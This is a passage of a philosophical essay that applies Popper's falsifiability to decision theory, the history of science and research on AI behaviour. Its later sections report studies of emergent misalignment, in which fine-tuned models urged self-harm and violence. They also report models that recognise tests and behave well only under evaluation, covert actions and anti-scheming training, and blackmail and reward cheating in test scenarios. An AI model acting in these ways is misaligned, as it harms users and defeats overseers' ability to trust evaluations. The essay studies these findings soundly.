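Eleven questions are therefore enough to test expected utility theory with ten states, whoever picks them. For Choquet expected utility with 20 states, the editor might have to insist on more than 184,756 questions. Answering that many at ten seconds each would take one person about 64 eight-hour days, and the person's preferences would have to stay the same throughout. For the max–min theory with three or more states, no questionnaire is long enough to satisfy an editor who knows nothing about how the theorist chose the questions.

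These figures depend on how Basu and Echenique state the theories. Both authors assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, and without this assumption all three theories would be harder to refute. They also place no restrictions on the sets of probabilities in the max–min theory. Limiting the complexity of these sets would make the theory's VC dimension finite. They suggest that theories of this kind need such restrictions for favourable evidence to be credible.

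Even if a theory has infinite VC dimension, a critic who chooses questions to catch it out may need only one to refute it. For example, someone who prefers a guaranteed 10 euros to a guaranteed 20 euros would refute all three theories with a single answer. The figures in the table measure how much data we need if we don't trust the person who chose the questions.

### Tests that are missing, shared or borrowed

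When tests are hard, the preference rule can mislead researchers by giving a theory credit for potential falsifiers that nobody can check. Suppose one physicist in Eötvös's time claims that the equivalence principle holds exactly, and another claims only that it holds to within one part in a trillion. The exact claim forbids more, so the rule favours it. But no instrument of the time could detect a deviation that small, so the two physicists would run the same experiments and expect the same results. By the earlier calculation of expected information, a test that nobody can run yields no bits, so the exact claim's extra content gives it no advantage until someone builds a better instrument.

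Two rival theories may also forbid many results that scientists can easily check, but forbid the same ones. Lorentz came to hold that motion through the ether affects measuring rods and clocks in a way that makes the motion undetectable. Einstein's special relativity makes the same predictions without the ether. Both forbid far more than a vague theory compatible with any result of the Michelson–Morley experiment, so the rule favours either of them over that theory. But a more accurate version of the experiment would not help physicists choose between Lorentz and Einstein, since the same results would count against both. Popper wrote in 1982 that no experiment had yet decided between the two interpretations. He thought evidence of instantaneous action at a distance would force physicists to return to Lorentz's.

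Different explanations of why neural networks generalise can make the same prediction. Whether a researcher credits the optimiser or the volume of good solutions, she will predict that a network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new images. She could confirm this on a hundred datasets without learning which explanation is right.

If the decisive test is too expensive, researchers may run a cheaper one and rely on its result instead. For example, they might train small networks to learn about large ones. The prediction for the large network then depends on the auxiliary assumption that it behaves like the small ones, which is Duhem's problem again. This assumption can fail in double descent, where test error rises to a peak as networks grow and then falls again. Someone who stopped at the peak might wrongly conclude that even larger networks would do worse.

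The preference rule makes this mistake easier because it ranks claims about all networks above claims about large ones, and an inexpensive test on one small network can refute a claim about all networks. The same claim restricted to large networks may still be true, but a researcher who has just seen the universal version fail may drop the whole idea. She could guard against this by repeating the test at several sizes and checking whether the result changes, though a trend can still reverse beyond the largest network she can test. Tests of predictions about AI systems that nobody has built yet also depend on substitutes.

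### Copernicus and atomism

The rule can also lead scientists to drop a young theory for one that makes more precise predictions but explains less. Popper's own examples include the theory that the earth moves. According to the Gifford Lectures' *Copernicus, Kepler, Galileo*, Aristarchus of Samos proposed a system much like Copernicus's in the third century BC. Hipparchus, regarded as the greatest observer in ancient astronomy, rejected it about a hundred years later.

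When Copernicus revived the idea that the earth circles the sun in 1543, the older view still had much in its favour. Physics Today's *The Copernican myths* points out that Aristotle's model explained why objects fall to the ground and why the earth is round, while the new one created many difficulties. One was that nearby stars should appear to shift against distant ones over the year, but nobody could see them do so. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away, which must have sounded like an excuse, particularly if they didn't say how far. They were right, but astronomers did not reliably measure the shift until 1838.

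Popper discusses Copernicus in *Das Abgrenzungsproblem* (1974), where he distinguishes two kinds of boldness. Copernicus was bold in contradicting what everyone believed and what anyone could apparently see. But he proposed no crucial experiment that people could carry out to refute either his theory or its rival. He reinterpreted the known observations without changing them. To that extent, Popper calls his theory unscientific or metaphysical, though he acknowledges that Copernicus made some minor predictions and that the theory contributed enormously to the beginnings of modern science.

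Decisive observations became possible about 70 years later, when Galileo turned a telescope on the planets. He saw Venus go through a full set of phases like the moon's, which Ptolemy's earth-centred system did not allow. Even this did not show that the earth moves. In Tycho Brahe's system, the sun circles the earth and the other planets circle the sun, so Venus has the same phases as in Copernicus's.

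Crupi (2023) describes a popular thesis that anyone who accepted Copernicus's theory between 1543 and about 1600 was lucky, because their belief was true but not adequately justified. Even if this thesis is correct, it does not imply that astronomers should have stopped working on the theory. Kepler's work on it led him to precise predictions, and he gave up several of his favourite ideas when they disagreed with Brahe's observations.

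Atomism went untested for much longer. The ancient theory held that matter consists of particles too small to see, but it did not specify their size or speed, so it ruled out very little. By the late nineteenth century, the laws of heat gave exact relations between measurable quantities such as pressure and temperature. Ernst Mach and Wilhelm Ostwald wanted science to rely on such laws and do without atoms. A chemist who compared the two approaches only by which of their claims could be tested might well have agreed with them.

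In 1905 Einstein calculated how far the impacts of molecules should move a tiny speck floating in water. The typical distance grows with the square root of the time, so the speck should drift about twice as far in four minutes as in one. Jean Perrin's measurements agreed with the theory, and Ostwald, who like Mach had defended a rival theory of matter, changed his mind. Popper counts the specks' random motion as a refutation of that rival theory. But Einstein could do the calculation only because earlier physicists had kept working on atoms without a decisive test.

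Popper recognised that ideas may need time to become testable. He compared them to particles suspended in a liquid, some of which eventually settle on the layers of tested theory at the bottom. His examples include atomism and the motion of the earth, and he says such ideas may have helped bring order to people's picture of the world before anyone could test them. In his view, they became scientific only when experiment or observation could decide between them and a rival. The preference rule does not require anyone to abandon the theory that ranks lower, but harm comes when scientists treat a low ranking as a reason to stop working on a theory.

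Historians remember the untestable ideas that succeeded, so these cases are a biased sample. Many others stayed vague for centuries and came to nothing. We would need to know how many failed before concluding that such ideas usually deserve patience.

### Excuses

Relaxing the rule for theories that are hard to test would also help people who do not want their theories tested. The Scottish chemist Joseph Black, whom Popper quotes, warned that "a nice adaptation of conditions will make almost any hypothesis agree with the phenomena".

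Popper's main example is Marxism. He thought it had once made definite predictions that capitalism would destroy itself and that common ownership would replace it first in the most developed economies. Instead, capitalism survived, and the first communist revolutions took place in relatively undeveloped countries. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his view, Marxists could blame counter-revolutionaries for this without saying which counter-revolutionary actions had made the difference or what people should now expect. A Marxist could fairly say that the theory was difficult to test because society is hard to experiment on, but that would not excuse ignoring the tests that had already taken place.

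Researchers can also protect explanations of neural networks from failed tests, and not only by adding narrow ad hoc hypotheses fit to a single phenomenon. If a claim fails on small networks, its author can say that it was only ever about large ones. If it then fails on a large network, she can say that the network wasn't large enough. Her first reply may be reasonable, as double descent shows. But we can distinguish it from an excuse only if she said beforehand how large a network had to be, or if her reply implies something new that others can check.

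Popper imagines someone who is shown a black swan and says it can't be a swan, because swans are essentially white. That person has changed what counts as a potential falsifier. To prevent this, Popper suggests requiring anyone who calls a theory scientific to describe some conditions under which they would consider it refuted.

Einstein declared that he would consider general relativity refuted if certain predictions disagreed with observation. *Das Abgrenzungsproblem* adds that he did not promise to consider it true if they succeeded. He thought it was at best an approximation to a more unified theory that nobody had yet found.

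### Counting only the tests that decide

A middle position is to count only the potential falsifiers that scientists can check and that distinguish the rival hypotheses, and to ask each side to say in advance what would change its mind. The exact equivalence principle would then get no credit for ruling out deviations too small to detect, and neither Einstein nor Lorentz would get credit for predictions that their theories share. A researcher who relied on small networks would have to say beforehand whether the results would count as evidence about large ones.

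On this position, a theory's standing would depend on when it is assessed, which laboratory assesses it and which rival it is compared with. A theory might gain an advantage when someone builds a better telescope, even though the theory itself has not changed. Vignero and Wenmackers already let degrees of falsifiability depend on the available experiments. To keep Popper's terms clear, one can leave the degree of falsifiability as he defined it and judge separately which of a theory's potential falsifiers can be checked in practice.

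This approach may also give no ranking where scientists most want one. Newton's and Einstein's theories predicted different shifts in the apparent positions of stars near the sun during the 1919 eclipse. An accurate measurement had to contradict at least one theory, so it was a test of both. Counting such tests gives scientists a good reason to observe the eclipse, but no reason to prefer either theory beforehand.

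A scientist who followed the middle position strictly would also have neglected atomism in 1850, when nobody had a decisive test for it. Somebody has to work on theories before they can be tested, as Einstein did when he calculated how far a speck drifts in water. A laboratory could set aside some time for this work and ask the people doing it what kind of test they hope to find, though they may not be able to say how long finding it will take.

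## Rival accounts of how AI systems will behave in new situations

Two accounts of what a trained system has learned can make the same predictions for every training example, and for every test drawn from the same source, yet make different predictions for a situation nobody has tried. More test data from that source cannot show which account is right. To find out, someone has to create the new situation or wait until it arises.

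### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play a simple video game called CoinRun. The network controlled a character that started at the left of each level, dodged enemies and earned a reward only by reaching a coin. Training made the actions that led to rewards more likely. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. A program kept generating new levels, so the network could not memorise a route, and it became good at reaching the coin.

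An observer could say that the network had learned to go to the coin or to go right. Both hypotheses rule out a character that stands still, but no training level could refute one without refuting the other. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the character usually ran past it to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

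The goal "go to the wall" would explain the same behaviour, so Langosco and colleagues also tried levels with an end wall that the character could pass through. The character reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Yet the part of the system that estimates future rewards gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so a single description of the system's goal would not have fitted both that part and the part that chooses actions.

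Popper's preference rule doesn't help predict the outcome, because each of these hypotheses has potential falsifiers that the others lack. In another experiment, a network learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When researchers then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89 percent of the time. "Find the yellow thing" and "find the line" seem to rule out about the same number of outcomes, and nothing in the training favoured either.

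The rule of preferring the more falsifiable hypothesis ranks "the character will collect the coin wherever it lies" above "the character will collect the coin at the right-hand end". Moving the coin once could refute the broader claim, so it is a good claim to test first, but not one to rely on before it is tested.

More varied training largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels made the character much less likely to ignore it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that if the coin could lie anywhere in the last 20 percent of a training level, the network learned to find it anywhere. But someone had to think of moving the coin, and it is much harder to list everything a language model might have learned instead of what its developers intended.

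### A narrow task with broad effects

Jan Betley and colleagues found such a case by accident and described it in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, by training it further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asked for help with a programming task and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

They then asked the model about other things, such as what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, meaning roughly that they were malicious or promoted harm. The original model almost never gave such answers. The fine-tuned model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a quick way to get money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

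Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching a security class. The model apparently generalized from what the examples implied about whoever would write such code, rather than from the flawed code itself.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

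As with the coin, the training examples fit more than one description. They would match a model that writes insecure code only when asked for code, and also one that harms users whenever it can. It is unclear why training produces so much of the broader harmful behaviour.

### What each explanation forbids

Language models first learn to continue text from an enormous collection of documents, a stage called pre-training, and this text contains many kinds of people. The most prominent explanation, proposed by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) in *The Persona Selection Model*, is that models learn to simulate these characters and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on bad examples could then strengthen a nastier character.

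Others think the broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning wears away the model's earlier safety training. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that bad behaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, suggest that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep different characters apart.

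In a bold form, each of these explanations forbids something.

| Explanation | Finding that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning strengthens a bad character that the model already knew | Suppressing the internal features of that character leaves the misalignment unchanged |
| The broad solution is easier to learn than the narrow one | Training finds, just as easily, a solution that fits the examples and leaves other behaviour intact |
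| Fine-tuning only removes safety training | A model that never had safety training becomes broadly misaligned too |
| Misalignment spreads by resemblance to the training data | Questions unlike the training data elicit answers as bad as similar ones do |
| Fine-tuning makes the model confuse characters | A misaligned model plays different characters as distinctly and consistently as before |

As with the explanations of why networks generalise, the subclass relation does not rank these, and several of them could be true together.

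### Switching a character on and off

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation based on characters by examining GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million features. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad examples, then strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of them controlled misalignment especially well. Strengthening the most effective one, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in fine-tuned models.

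The explanation could have failed this test, but anyone who tries 1,000 features and keeps the best ten is likely to find some that work. The same features also worked in models fine-tuned on different subjects, which is more impressive.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to four models whose weights are public. Strengthening single features made up to 62 percent of a model's answers misaligned, and the researchers could also bring misaligned models back almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

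Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a smaller effect. They took the direction in a model's activity that corresponds to the bad character and added it to another model that shared only its pre-training. About 2.8 percent of the second model's answers were then misaligned, compared with 1.1 percent when random directions were added. Removing the direction from a misaligned model roughly halved its misalignment. So the character seems to cause some of the misalignment, but something else must account for the other half.

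Lost protection may explain part of the rest. The simple version of that explanation, that fine-tuning just undoes the model's training to refuse harmful requests, has failed. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had this training. It started with a misalignment score of 7 percent, confined to a few subjects, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version. But OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features become less active after fine-tuning, and that strengthening them again can restore good behaviour. Weakening many of them in the original model did little harm, so they seem to suppress misalignment, but losing them does not seem to be enough to cause it.

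### Looking for a narrow solution

Anna Soligo and colleagues compared the efficiency and stability of the broad and narrow solutions and found the broad one much easier to reach. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, then looked for an exception. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the training steps changed over time. They found no run that fitted the advice at least as well as another but behaved clearly better on other questions.

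The explanation survived a test it could have failed, but the test was not very severe. The experiment varied only the training schedule, for one model and one set of examples, and a narrow solution might be easy to reach by some other method.

Misalignment can also spread without training. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts how bad examples in the prompt can be enough, although the model's weights stay the same. An explanation based on which weights are easiest to reach cannot cover that case. Its defenders can restrict it to fine-tuning, but this makes it less universal, and they would then need evidence that the effects of prompts and fine-tuning have different causes.

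### Distance from the training data

Before fine-tuning a model, Li and colleagues measured how closely its internal activity on a question resembled its average activity on the fine-tuning examples. They then fine-tuned the model and had another language model score its answers for evil. Across twelve combinations of models and training data, questions whose activity was closer to that average tended to get more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

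These figures probably exaggerate how well distance predicts the answer to any single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the random variation, and they reported the best-performing layer of each network. For every kind of training data except the insecure code, the closer questions were also more open-ended, so they may have left more room for evil answers.

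Li and colleagues also tested the explanation based on characters. They reasoned that if fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil character, instructing the original model to be evil should produce the same pattern. The table gives the correlation between distance and evil for four models, with insecure code as the training data.

| Model | After fine-tuning | Instructed to be evil | Shown eight evil answers |
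|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The last column supports treating prompts and fine-tuning as different cases. The column for instructed models is less clear. Its average is close to zero, which Li and colleagues take as evidence against the character explanation, but it combines two strong trends in opposite directions. For Olmo, the instruction produced the same trend as fine-tuning.

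A defender could also say that fine-tuning strengthens a bad character without making the model switch to it completely, so the character appears mainly in familiar surroundings. That would fit all four models, but it would also fit many other patterns unless the defender says in advance which surroundings count as familiar.

Some researchers made a bolder version of this explanation, claiming that models fine-tuned on different bad data all shift in nearly the same direction, and it has fared worse. Li and colleagues confirmed the claim for bad medical and financial advice, whose directions in Olmo had an average similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). But the similarity between medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the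 insecure-code direction increased them to 15.3 percent. So there is no single direction for misalignment, although there may still be several bad characters.

When the researchers rewrote the same training content as code instead of advice, it produced about half as much misalignment.

### Why the explanations remain hard to separate

Much of the new evidence fits more than one explanation. Costa and Vicente asked fine-tuned models to answer questionnaires while playing various characters. In four model families, models trained on harmful data gave more extreme answers and contradicted themselves more often than models trained on harmless data. Costa and Vicente's theory predicts this, but one strong character that keeps intruding on the others could have similar effects.

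Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that researchers have supported each explanation with different models, training data and methods, so nobody can tell which differences matter. They therefore fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets using the same procedure and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination.

Their results count against the idea that fine-tuning always brings out the same character. They compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave the same number of misaligned answers to the original eight questions. In 68 percent of these pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.2, on a scale from no change to the worst possible, in at least one kind of behaviour. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the eight questions in these models, but it increased discrimination.

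One model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed whatever data it was fine-tuned on. This does not necessarily refute the explanations that say narrow training has broad effects, because their prediction depended on the auxiliary assumption that the training could change the model enough. That assumption may have been false, since Domingues and colleagues suspect that their fine-tuning method did not reach most of the layers in which this model combines information from different words.

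The effect may be less robust than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 good examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports a similarly quick recovery, but this depended largely on the good and bad examples having answers of different lengths. When the lengths matched, models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

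### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments rely on a model behaving in tests as it would elsewhere. If it can detect a test, a good result is weaker evidence.

Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every five situations it thinks are real, but never in one it recognises as a test. If it recognises none of the tests, it has about a 1 percent chance of passing twenty in a row, so a perfect score would favour, by about 87 to 1, the hypothesis that the model always behaves well. If it recognises 90 percent of the tests, it has a 67 percent chance of passing all twenty, and a perfect score would favour that hypothesis by only 1.5 to 1. The model would have to pass about 220 tests in a row to bring the ratio back to 87 to 1. If it recognises every test, it will pass them all under either hypothesis, so more tests would not help researchers tell the two apart.

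Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI encountered this problem in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, fell from 13 to 0.4 percent of cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini.

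But the models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be being tested. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising tests, although the experiment does not show how much.

Later that month Anthropic reported that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicions that it was being tested in about 13 percent of conversations in an automated test. The model may have recognised the test more often than this, because a model need not write down everything that affects its behaviour. When Anthropic weakened the internal features associated with the suspicion, some bad behaviour increased.

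A model can pass tests even without recognising them, if they leave out the situations in which it behaves badly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good examples into the bad ones, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and adding a prompt that gives the bad behaviour an innocent explanation. All three could make a model look well behaved in standard tests, but the misalignment could return when a prompt contained certain cues. Qureshi, summarising an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, reports that prompts resembling the original training data often had this effect.

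"The remedy works everywhere" is a stronger claim than "the remedy works in standard tests". Researchers following the preference rule would have tested the stronger claim, and testing it exposed the problem, but they could not have used the rule to choose which cues to try.

### The charge that forecasts of catastrophe are unfalsifiable

The largest disagreement about how AI systems will behave in new situations concerns systems more powerful than people. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that systems trained by anything like current methods would end up with preferences alien to ours and, once powerful enough, would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.

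Matthew Barnett had earlier complained that researchers at the institute rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theory look unfalsifiable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) develop this complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence, but that a theory about current training methods should have consequences for the models those methods have already produced. Millions of people use these models every day in situations that never came up in training, and they rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everybody.

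Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of friendly motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that we could dismiss any good behaviour this way. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should think so without specific evidence. If the theory fits friendly and hostile models equally well, it makes no prediction about current models.

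The comparison with cookies is a good one, but we trust the colleague partly because we know how people behave when they could do harm and get away with it. Nobody has comparable experience with an AI system that could overpower us. The CoinRun network also had an excellent record of reaching coins, but that record did not hold once researchers moved the coin.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence from existing models, including blackmail in a test scenario, cheating on programming tasks and a chatbot that called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues object that these are all human kinds of bad behaviour, so they fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. The work on emergent misalignment partly supports this objection, since the features behind it respond to stories about villains. According to Qureshi, Evans also thinks that most sophisticated agency in models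 works through such characters and not through something alien underneath, but suspects that cheating to gain rewards may be an exception. A powerful system with the character of a human villain would still be unsafe.

### The optimist's predictions

Defenders of the pessimistic forecast reply that the optimistic one is just as untested. Optimists expect that if developers keep finding and fixing problems, AI systems will still behave well when they are powerful enough to overcome us. For the next few years, optimists expect mostly friendly models, occasional failures and gradual improvement. Pessimists expect much the same while the systems are weak. The two sides disagree about what happens once systems are powerful enough to overcome us, which nobody has yet observed.

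They also complain that critics changed their objection. Many people used to say that powerful AI was not coming, and some who have since changed their minds now dismiss the rest of the forecast as unfalsifiable. The complaint is fair against anyone who did this, but being right about how capable AI would become is only weak evidence of being right about its motives.

Barnett and colleagues have a good answer to the claim that the two sides predict the same things. They expect AI systems to gain power gradually, with many able to resist control in some circumstances but not others. Dangerous tendencies should therefore appear first in systems that people can still correct, as has happened so far with cars, planes and language models. A sudden failure without such warnings would count against their view. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the fixes that worked on weak systems to fail on strong ones,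 because only a strong system could get away with resisting. On their view, even a long run of successful fixes on weak systems would be little evidence that fixes will work on strong ones.

Both pessimists and optimists can cite the persistence of misalignment after remedies that appeared to work. It shows that a fix can pass the usual tests and fail elsewhere, as the pessimists fear. But researchers found the failure by testing, before anyone was seriously hurt, which is how the optimists expect things to go.

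### Why falsifiability is not symmetric

Some people who accept the optimists' charge deny that the two sides are equally unfalsifiable. In Popper's strict sense, only the claim "No AI system will ever cause a catastrophe" is falsifiable, because a catastrophe caused by an AI system, which could happen tomorrow, would refute it. The claim "An AI system will some day cause a catastrophe" has no deadline, so no number of quiet years can contradict it.

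Whether the pessimists' theory is falsifiable depends on its wording. "If anyone trains a superintelligence by current methods, everyone will be dead within a year" is falsifiable too, since survivors a year later would refute it. But this version is hard to test in practice, because the decisive test could kill everyone.

The asymmetry also shrinks if evidence can make a hypothesis more or less probable without settling it. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.5 to a catastrophe within twenty years, spread evenly over the period, and 0.5 to no catastrophe. After ten years without one, the probability of a catastrophe should fall to one third. But if the theory predicts a catastrophe only once systems pass a certain level of ability, uneventful years before then should hardly change the probability. Pessimists who want credit for a testable theory should specify that level, and optimists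 should say what kind of warning they expect before systems reach it.

A reader of a crosspost of the essay objected specifically to the demand for empirical evidence. An argument can indeed give us reason to expect something nobody has observed. Engineers, for example, reject some bridge designs without building them, but they rely on theories of materials that have passed many tests. The dispute is partly about whether the pessimists have comparably well-tested theories.

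### Falsifiability and precaution

Under the strict form of the asymmetry, the preference rule has the awkward result of favouring the claim that no AI system will ever cause a catastrophe, because this forbids more than the undated rival claim that some system eventually will. If preferring a theory means testing it first, researchers should look hard for ways to refute it. They can do this fairly safely with weak systems in closed environments. Releasing a powerful system to see what happens would also be a test, but it could cause a catastrophe, so Peirce's remark that a trial commits us to nothing is false in such cases.

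The rule gives no reason to believe the optimistic claim or to act as if it were true. Suppose that delaying a system for a year costs 1 billion euros and lowers the probability of a 10-trillion-euro disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay then prevents an average loss of 10 billion euros, so it is worthwhile for anyone who decides by average costs. This calculation does not depend on how falsifiable the forecast of disaster is.

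The basis for the tenth of a percentage point does matter. Anyone can invent a danger that no experiment can rule out, and if high stakes alone justified precautions, we would have to take them against every such danger, including dangers that call for opposite measures. The demand of Barnett and colleagues is strongest here. When nobody can test a forecast directly, its probability has to come from evidence for its premises, and a premise about how training shapes motives should have some consequences that people can check now.

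Some precautions also make the forecasts easier to test. A developer could give a model new powers one at a time, vary the situations it faces as widely as possible, and announce beforehand which behaviour would lead the developer to withdraw the new powers. Barnett and colleagues could see this as the ordinary way to make a technology safe. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that it works only while the developer can still take the powers back.
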